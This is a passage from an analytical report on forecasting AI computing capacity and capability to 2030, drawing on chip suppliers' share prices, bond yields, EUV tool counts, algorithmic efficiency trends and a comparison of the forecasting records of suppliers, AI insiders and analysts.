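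The increase in the 2026 budget is too small to explain the fall by itself. TSMC was worth roughly $1.9 trillion, so a 2% fall removed about $38 billion of value. Even if investors thought TSMC would waste the entire $8 billion increase, the shares should have lost only about 0.4%. Investors may have expected TSMC to lose much of the Arizona money as well, or worried about profit margins, which managers had said the new 2-nanometer process would reduce for a while.

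But other companies' shares fell too. Nvidia lost 2.4%, Micron 5.6%, the chip designer Marvell 8.7% and SK Hynix more than 13%. Investors seem to have become more worried about AI demand in general, even though TSMC had just told them it was strong. If they had feared only that TSMC was building too much, Nvidia should have gained, because it would get more chips, perhaps at better prices. Memory makers should have gained too, since every additional accelerator needs HBM. Goldman's brokerage arm found that hedge funds had cut their holdings of AI and chip shares to the lowest level of the year, so some of the selling may have had little to do with TSMC's news.

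Valuations over several months are better evidence than one day's trading. During 2025, an index of AI infrastructure shares that Goldman follows rose 44%, while analysts' forecasts of the companies' earnings two years ahead rose only 9%. Investors were paying about a third more for each dollar of expected profit, so they either expected the boom to last longer or had become less worried about risk.

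TSMC's valuation in August 2026 suggested more caution. Its shares cost about 16.5 times the earnings analysts expected for 2027, below the average of 18 times since 2017. Analysts expected those earnings to be more than twice the 2025 level. A below-average valuation for such a fast-growing company suggests that investors doubted the growth would last much beyond 2027, though the risk of a war over Taiwan probably lowered the price too.

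Share prices may also affect how much suppliers build. If a bigger capex budget lowers the share price, managers who own shares or fear angry investors have a reason to build less. Their capex would then understate the demand they expect.

### Slow news between customers and suppliers

Suppliers' share prices can take weeks to reflect news about their customers. In *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini (2008) used American companies' disclosures of their largest customers to rank suppliers each month by how their customers' shares had performed in the previous month. Buying the suppliers whose customers had done best and betting against those whose customers had done worst earned more than 1.5% a month, after allowing for common risk factors.

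One of Cohen and Frazzini's examples is Coastcast, which made golf club heads and sold about half of them to Callaway. When Callaway warned of weak sales in June 2001, Callaway's shares lost about 30% in two days, but Coastcast's barely moved for weeks. The connection was public, because Coastcast had named Callaway as its main customer in its filings. Cohen and Frazzini found that the delay was shorter when more of the mutual funds that held a supplier also held its customer, which suggests that investors' inattention caused the delay.

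Investors are much less likely to overlook news about the largest AI suppliers. In July 2026 they sold Nvidia, Micron and SK Hynix shares on the same day as TSMC shares. A delayed price reaction is more plausible for small companies that make parts for EUV tools or turbines, because their shareholders may not follow AI closely. Even then, the advantage would last weeks or months, so it would help a trader far more than someone forecasting AI in 2030.

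### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Share prices are hard to use for forecasting AI progress. Faster economic growth from AI would raise profits, but it could also raise the interest rate investors use to discount those profits, and an AI that killed everyone would make shares worthless. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates are a clearer guide. These should rise if investors expect AI either to make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

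People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them when they are rich. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save either. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard model, the real rate is approximately

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is zero, the real rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

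Investors who consider such an outcome possible but not certain would change rates much less. Suppose there is a probability p that one of the two extremes arrives well before a bond matures in T years. In that case the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to its owner, so the bond's price today should fall by a fraction p. Its yearly yield then rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 30% chance of transformative AI adds about 1.2 percentage points to the yield of a 30-year bond, and a 10% chance adds only 0.35 points, which government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide. A 30% chance of transformative AI within a few years would be easier to see, because it would add about 3.6 points to the yield of a 10-year bond. Ordinary interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI soon, but investors may still give it a moderate chance.

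Chow and his coauthors used inflation-protected government bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to test the link between economic growth and interest rates. High real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar relationship using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Expected growth never reached 30% in any of these countries, so applying the results to growth that fast requires a large extrapolation.

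In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

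A third possibility is that the model is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI produces valuable new goods, for example, an extra dollar could stay useful even to people who are already rich, so they would still want to save.

A model by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches the opposite result from Chow and his coauthors. In it, AI raises annual growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Most of the gains go to shareholders, while workers, who expect to lose income, want to save more in safe bonds. Low interest rates could therefore accompany very rapid growth.

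### Bond yields around new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields changed around AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 major model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It measures the total change in yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it. These long windows allow for leaks and slow reactions, but they overlap, so the paper uses a regression to separate the effects of nearby releases.

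Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that a change as large as the one in the 15-day windows would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For the 30-day windows it was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

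They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. The result doesn't depend on any single release, but it can lose statistical significance if two or three are left out. One of the dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which also moved bond markets.

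In the simplest version of the standard model, the falls imply that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of yearly risk. Investors are unlikely to have become so much more pessimistic about growth during an AI boom, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible. Maresca's model offers one alternative explanation. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain.

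Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because AI improves the government's finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their data on 17 releases, 10-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days, which would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release. That is much easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American government default, which should have fallen if this explanation were right.

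*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) poses a more serious challenge by adding many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases, as in the original study, but rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones. The overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Investors may expect open and closed models to benefit different people, but the pattern could also come from unrelated events near the release dates.

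Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting, systematic change in Nvidia's share price around the AI model releases they studied, whether the releases suggested faster or slower progress. This weakens the case for tracking AI capability through suppliers' shares. Investors may have expected most releases well in advance, and a better model may not raise chip sales if it also needs less computing for each task.

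Economists can also infer beliefs about AI from investment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms, which spent $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending. Andrews and Farboodi summarize the result as high expected economic growth with great uncertainty. The result depends heavily on the threat of bankruptcy. A company that can pay for most of its data centers from current profits could survive a disappointing investment, so it may be willing to spend the same amount with much less confidence in a boom.

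## From factory capacity to AI capability by 2030

Chips for a data center that opens in 2030 must be made with machines ordered in 2028 or 2029, so suppliers' current plans give a rough ceiling on how much computing power the world can add by 2030, whatever the suppliers think of AI. Estimating what AI will be able to do from that ceiling is much harder.

### Seven hundred EUV tools

Dylan Patel expects EUV tools to become the tightest limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029. To find out how many tools a gigawatt of data center needs, Patel starts with Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, including 20 passes through an EUV tool. Those wafers alone need

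55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes

and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Most of the difference is memory, at roughly five passes per wafer.

A tool processes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 tools per gigawatt. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools, and the output he forecasts for ASML would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. If all of them made only AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new data centers a year.

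By this count, Sam Altman's gigawatt a week would take 182 tools, or about a quarter of the total. Patel finds that reasonable, because he expected OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Nvidia Blackwell chips deployed in 2026. Meeting Dario Amodei's forecast that the industry will build 300 gigawatts in 2029 would take 1,050 tools, but only about 535 will be in place by the end of 2028, even if ASML reaches its latest targets. At Patel's tool speed, the industry could build about half of Amodei's figure if it used all of those tools for AI chips.

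### How far the limit could move

Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV tools. If the industry adds 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2026, AI is using about 35 to 70 tools, or 13 to 25% of those installed. That share can rise if AI companies outbid other buyers, as they have for memory. A tool that arrives late in 2030 won't produce finished chips that year, so only tools in place by about the end of 2029 count. There will be around 645 of them if ASML makes 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027, and 110 in both 2028 and 2029.

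Tool speed could matter more than the number of tools. Patel left out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple, though he mentions that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. ASML rates its current standard tool at more than 200 wafers an hour, compared with Patel's figure of 75. That rating assumes a low dose of light, and many layers need more. The installed tools also include slow old ones, so the true average is well below 200. If the average were 100 instead of 75, the ceiling would rise by a third. More complex chips could cancel some of the gain by needing more EUV passes per wafer.

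How much computing a gigawatt of electricity supports depends on the chips' efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), the peak performance per watt of AI chips improved by a factor of 1.28 a year from 2010 to 2024. If the trend continues, a gigawatt of servers will be equivalent to about 3.4 million H100s in 2030, up from roughly a million in 2025.

The table combines these factors. The shares, speeds and efficiencies are guesses meant to show how sensitive the result is.

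| For 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools in use | 570 | 645 | 700 |
| Share of tools working for AI | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Net speed gain over Patel's figure | None | 25% | 50% |
| New data centers the chips could fill (GW) | 49 | 115 | 225 |
| H100 equivalents per gigawatt | 2 million | 3.4 million | 5 million |
| New computing power (H100 equivalents) | 100 million | 390 million | 1.1 billion |

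Capacity could exceed even the high case. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested returning to 7-nanometer chips, which factories can make without EUV. Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 does 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, while a Blackwell chip does a little over 1,000 trillion, partly because of better design. He thought old factories might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel replied that the performance gap is larger in practice. A big model runs on many chips at once (DeepSeek used 160), and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips, so splitting a model across more, weaker chips wastes much of their computing power. Still, he thought a return to older chips could happen if computing became valuable enough.

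### Is the limit above or below the trend?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If 2.5-fold annual growth continued, the world would add about 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 1.3 billion in 2030.

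That is more than even the high case allows. After 2026, growth in new computing power would have to slow to about 1.9-fold a year in the middle case and 1.3-fold in the low case. The current trend can continue until 2030 only if most of the world's EUV capacity goes to AI and both the tools and the chips improve quickly.

Funding might limit AI capacity before EUV supply does. A gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and $50 billion according to Dylan Patel. At those prices, the middle case would cost $4.4–5.8 trillion in 2030. The $1.1 trillion a year that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend would buy only 22 to 29 gigawatts, far less than the low case. Power supply could also be a tighter limit than EUV. The EUV calculation is therefore most useful for ruling out very high forecasts such as Amodei's, and does little to show which of the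 lower ones is right.

A shortage of skilled workers could also be a limit, though perhaps not this decade. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that such shortages make it unlikely that chip factories alone could bring the world's cumulative AI computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. That is about 20,000 times as many operations as all the chips in the middle case at the end of 2030 could perform in a year.

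### What it would allow a lab to train

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, which in turn used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a model that could barely write a coherent page. Epoch AI expected that electricity would limit training runs first. The chip supply alone would have allowed 9 × 10²⁹ operations, using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

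Current plans easily support the smaller figure. Running at 40% of peak speed, 22 million H100 equivalents could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a little over four months. In the low case, the world would have about 330 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2030, so one lab would need only about 7% of them.

Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity supply now looks too low. Epoch AI expected American data centers to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030, but Dylan Patel expected the country to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone. Most of the suppliers' own forecasts also proved too low within two years.

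According to Epoch AI, the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch also estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030 would require growth of only threefold a year. If fivefold growth continued, a run at the end of 2030 would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations, and one lab would need nearly half of all the chips in the middle case for four months.

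Labs can increase their computing faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple would then require AI investment to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

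Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) predicts a slowdown for a different reason. It argues that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds about a year to lead times, because the lab has to wait first for data centers, then for power plants and finally for new chip factories. Investors also want to see results before paying for the next step. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend puts around 2030 would arrive around 2035. OpenAI showed no sign of this slowdown in 2026, when it planned to triple its spending on computing to $50 billion. But a lab faces the longest delays, those for new factories, only when it needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

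### The falling price of a given performance

Even a perfect forecast of the number of chips would not show how much AI companies can get from each one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

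The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from answers needing less computing.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A much higher estimate, in the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, drew the objection that its method overestimates progress. Using any of these figures to predict the frontier is a problem because they measure how quickly companies learn to match something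 that already exists, which is easier than doing it first. For example, a small model can learn from a large one's answers.

Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold decline, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a factor of 10 for better software, smaller models and lower margins. Dylan Patel points out that the same H100 can produce more text, and much better text, with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, so he thinks the chip is worth more in 2026 than when it was new.

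### The same chips, very different AI

A common shortcut is to multiply hardware by software efficiency and call the product effective computing power. If labs have twice as many chips and their software needs half as much computing to get the same result, effective computing power rises fourfold. The table shows growth in effective computing power from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The hardware columns use the three cases above, in which the world's stock of AI chips grows about 6-, 16- and 36-fold.

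| Software improvement per year | Low chip supply | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 30 | 80 | 180 |
| 3-fold | 500 | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| 10-fold | 62,000 | 160,000 | 360,000 |

The most optimistic chip forecast gives about six times as much effective computing as the most pessimistic, while the fastest software forecast (tenfold growth a year) gives about 2,000 times as much as the slowest (1.5-fold). Tenfold is probably too high for the frontier, since it treats the whole remaining price decline as software progress and assumes that progress never slows. But even the gap between 1.5-fold and 3-fold growth changes effective computing more than the whole range of chip forecasts does. Someone who knew ASML's exact output in 2030 would still not know whether AI was about to make a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 or a much smaller one.

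Predicting abilities from effective computing adds more uncertainty. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a tenfold increase in training computing lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11%. The relationship was very regular, but nobody can tell from an 11% lower error which jobs a model will be able to do.

Recent history shows how loose the connection between chip supply and AI capability can be. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, on which the best models had been gaining about 6 points a year. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the rate rose to 14. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Extending the 14-point trend from the first reasoning model gives about 167, so Fable was roughly half a year ahead. Yet by September 2024 the growth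 of new computing power had slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, so a forecast based on chip sales would have predicted a slowdown just as progress sped up. Chips still mattered, because reasoning models use much more computing to answer each question.

Chip counts are also an unreliable guide to how much work AI can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The number of agents also depends on which model they run on. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Far fewer could run on the best models.

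This suggests that a chip shortage would limit how widely people can use AI before it stopped a leading lab from training a better model. Demand already exceeded supply in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Could AI advance quickly without more chips?

Some forecasters think factory plans could become almost irrelevant to AI capability. If AI becomes able to do the work of AI researchers, a lab could run many thousands of copies on chips it already has. The copies would find better algorithms, which would make each copy smarter or reduce the computing power it needs, giving the lab more research labor to find the next improvement. Dwarkesh Podcast calls this a software-only intelligence explosion. It could happen within the two or three years it takes to build one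 chip factory.

Supporters of this view can cite the falling price of AI, better results from old H100s, and the jump in progress that came with reasoning models. None of these gains required a new factory. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

The opposing argument is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. A thousand AI researchers will make slow progress if their lab can run only ten experiments at a time. Some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, so labs also have to run expensive tests on large models. Epoch AI's article on lead times predicts that a computing shortage would mean fewer or smaller experiments and slower discovery of new algorithms. Proponents cite the long record of performance improving with more computing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) calls growth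 in computing "the key to AI progress," while accepting that algorithms and data matter too.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let A be software efficiency and K the total research done so far, and suppose that

A = Kʳ

so that each doubling of K doubles efficiency r times. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, research speed rises in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Now suppose experiments matter as well, and labor has a weight of w in research speed while experiments have a weight of 1 − w. With the number of chips fixed, research speed rises only with Aʷ, and progress accelerates only if r × w is above 1.

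The table gives the time needed for ten doublings of efficiency, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months.

| What limits research | Number of chips stays fixed | Number of chips doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Only labor (w = 1) | 17 months | 12 months |
| Labor and experiments equally (w = 0.5) | 71 months | 28 months |

If only labor matters, doubling the chip supply every year saves about five months. If experiments matter as much as labor, it saves more than three and a half years, and TSMC's and ASML's plans become very important for predicting AI capability. Those who think only labor matters would likely reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them. The model leaves out this effect.

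Existing evidence can't determine the value of w, because software and hardware have improved together. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its researchers made its models more efficient. No leading lab has held its stock of chips constant for a few years to see whether software progress continued.

China offers a partial test of whether experiments are the main limit on AI progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If experiments were the main limit, China should have fallen far behind, yet Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best American ones. The test is only partial because Chinese labs can study American models and copy what works, which takes far fewer experiments than discovering it, while an AI that had to find the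 next algorithm itself would have nobody to copy.

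## The forecasting records compared

Suppliers, AI insiders and analysts all underestimated the AI boom, but they mostly forecast different things. A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same quantity from about the same date, and few exist.

### Matched forecasts

The log error, ln(forecast/outcome), makes forecasts of very different amounts comparable. It is zero for a perfect forecast. A forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69 and a forecast of twice the outcome scores +0.69, so the two errors count equally, although in percentages the first is 50% too low and the second is 100% too high. For small errors the two measures almost agree. For example, a log error of −0.11 means the forecast was about 10% too low.

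The table gives log errors in parentheses. A dash means that the group published no comparable forecast.

| Quantity (date of forecast) | Suppliers | AI insiders | Analysts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI chip revenue in 2024 (early 2024) | TSMC's: 1.5-fold (−0.69) | – | Nvidia's: 1.6-fold (−0.40) | TSMC's 3-fold, Nvidia's 2.4-fold |
| Growth of AI chip revenue in 2025 (early 2025) | TSMC's: 2-fold (+0.17) | – | Nvidia's: 1.5-fold (−0.11) | Both about 1.7-fold |
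| Alphabet's 2025 capex (November 2024 to February 2025) | – | $75 billion (−0.19) | $58.7 billion (−0.44) | About $91 billion |
| Hyperscalers' 2026 capex (early 2026) | – | About $600 billion (−0.27) | About $540 billion (−0.38) | $777–800 billion (latest estimates) |
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue (September 2024) | – | $11.6 billion (−0.11) | – | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 (October 2025) | – | $20–26 billion (−1.08) | – | $68 billion in the third quarter |

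Some of the paired forecasts don't measure quite the same thing. TSMC forecasts its own AI revenue and analysts forecast Nvidia's, so the first two rows compare growth instead of dollars. TSMC's figure for 2024 was a five-year average, so judging it against a single year is somewhat unfair. The insiders' figure for 2026 capex is Dylan Patel's round number for four companies' plans, and analysts may have counted a slightly different set of companies.

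TSMC's forecast for 2025 is the only one in the table that was too high. In January of that year, Fortune (2025) reported that C.C. Wei expected AI sales to double after tripling in 2024. Doubling would have brought AI sales to about $26 billion, but they came to roughly $22 billion. This figure is an estimate because TSMC gave the result only as a "high-teens" percentage of revenue, but even 19.5% would have been less than $24 billion.

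In the same month, TSMC forecast that its total sales would grow by a percentage in the mid-20s, according to TrendForce. They grew by 36%. Total sales were therefore about $10 billion higher than forecast while AI accelerator sales were about $4 billion lower, so sales of TSMC's other products must have beaten the forecast by about $14 billion. Some of that $14 billion came from AI demand, because servers full of accelerators also need CPUs and networking chips. TSMC was short of packaging capacity, so it may have forecast demand for accelerators correctly but overestimated how many it could deliver.

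No group's forecasts were clearly the best. Analysts did better than TSMC on AI chips in both years, though only slightly in 2025. Insiders did better than analysts on capex, but they were predicting their own budgets, and Alphabet's forecast was still 18% too low. The largest error in the table is in Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue, and it will be larger if revenue grew in the fourth quarter.

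### One boom is a small sample

Raising every forecast in the table by a third would have improved seven of the ten, but that doesn't make it a good rule. The ten forecasts cover three years of one boom and, in many cases, the same data centers, so they are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

Corning's sales show how quickly such a rule can fail. A forecaster who expected them to grow by half each year would have been almost exactly right in 2000. Late that year, the forecaster would have had an excellent record, and people who had warned of a slowdown would have looked foolish. Extending the same growth for two more years would have given $15.6 billion for 2002, when Corning sold $3.2 billion. The log error would have been +1.59, larger than any in the table.

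People also decide which forecasts to score after they know what grew, which creates a selection problem. Stratechery attributes part of TSMC's higher spending in 2021 to a belief in 5G. A comparison of 5G forecasts might well favor the pessimists, but few people are interested in making one.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI itself over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

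Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

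Company leaders were too optimistic in Todd's scoring, while Anthropic's revenue forecasts were much too low. This may be because the two kinds of forecast have different audiences. A bold prediction about AI's abilities helps a lab attract staff and investors, whereas a missed revenue forecast is embarrassing. Leaders may also have been roughly right about the technology but too pessimistic about how soon businesses would pay for it. When Dario Amodei limited Anthropic's purchases of computing power, he said he was worried that businesses would be slow to pay.

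Superforecasters predicted revenue better than they predicted abilities. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. If the superforecasters made this forecast in late 2025, they probably expected more revenue from Anthropic than the company itself did. If Anthropic had only met its goal of at most $26 billion, OpenAI would have needed at least $64 billion, about five times its 2025 revenue, to reach the combined forecast.

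The *AI 2027* scenario also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

A separate survey shows that forecasting AI's abilities well helps little with forecasting demand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who made forecasts around the end of 2024. Their median forecast for FrontierMath a year later was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on three other tests. Their biggest miss on a test was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue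 of $16 billion, and the three companies reached $30.4 billion, a log error of −0.64.

The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains part of their error. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. So a chipmaker could have known in 2024 exactly how good the models of 2025 would be and still have built too few factories.

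AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same at forecasting the next year as those who expected it later. A supplier therefore doesn't deserve extra weight just because it talks about transformative AI.

### Managers, analysts and overconfidence

Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of companies' annual earnings per share. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with wider economic factors, such as GDP or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders couldn't easily anticipate, as when a company had unusually high inventories, idle capacity or a loss. When earnings moved with the rest of the industry, the two were about equally accurate, even though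 analysts usually specialize in an industry.

Demand for AI chips depends mostly on industry-wide conditions, so these results would suggest that neither suppliers nor analysts have a great advantage in forecasting it, and the matched forecasts show none. Suppliers should know more than analysts about when a factory will open or how many wafers an existing line can produce, because these depend on the company's own actions.

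TSMC's overall growth lies somewhere in between, and management was ahead of at least one analyst, though only briefly. Until January 2025, TSMC expected mid-teens annual sales growth, close to the 15% that Morningstar (2025) forecast. TSMC then raised its multiyear forecast to 20%, and a year later to about 25%.

Executives are also far too sure of their forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of financial executives, mostly CFOs, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives made 13,346 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year, each with a range that should have had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The ranges contained it only 36.3% of the time. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

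The stock market isn't a CFO's specialty, but Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more, though the data couldn't show that overconfidence was the cause. Only 5 to 8% of the people invited to each survey usually answered.

Overconfidence makes a capacity plan harder to interpret. The foundry in the earlier example, whose customers mostly wait, has a critical ratio of 0.25. If it thinks its forecast has a log standard deviation of 0.4, it builds for 76% of its median demand forecast. If it recognized that the true figure was 0.8, it would build for only 58%. Overconfidence therefore leads it to build about 30% more from the same median forecast, which an outsider could easily mistake for greater optimism about AI. An overconfident firm with a ratio above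 0.5 builds less instead, because it sees less need for spare capacity.

CFOs correct this only slowly as they gain experience. A follow-up study by Boutros, Ben-David, Graham, Harvey and Payne examined what CFOs did after the market's return fell outside their range. Benefits Canada reports that they widened the next range by about 7.5 percentage points on average but needed to widen it by another 23.1 points. Even the CFOs with the longest records in the survey never became well calibrated.

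Published guidance has a different bias, which is often deliberate. In a 2021 survey of 357 public-company executives, described by Bloomberg, more than three quarters thought their earnings were very likely to fall within their guidance, but the researchers found that this happens about 30% of the time. In interviews, most managers admitted that they set guidance low so they could beat it. TSMC regularly beats its sales forecasts, perhaps partly because it sets them low on purpose, but deliberate caution is unlikely to explain errors as large as Anthropic's.

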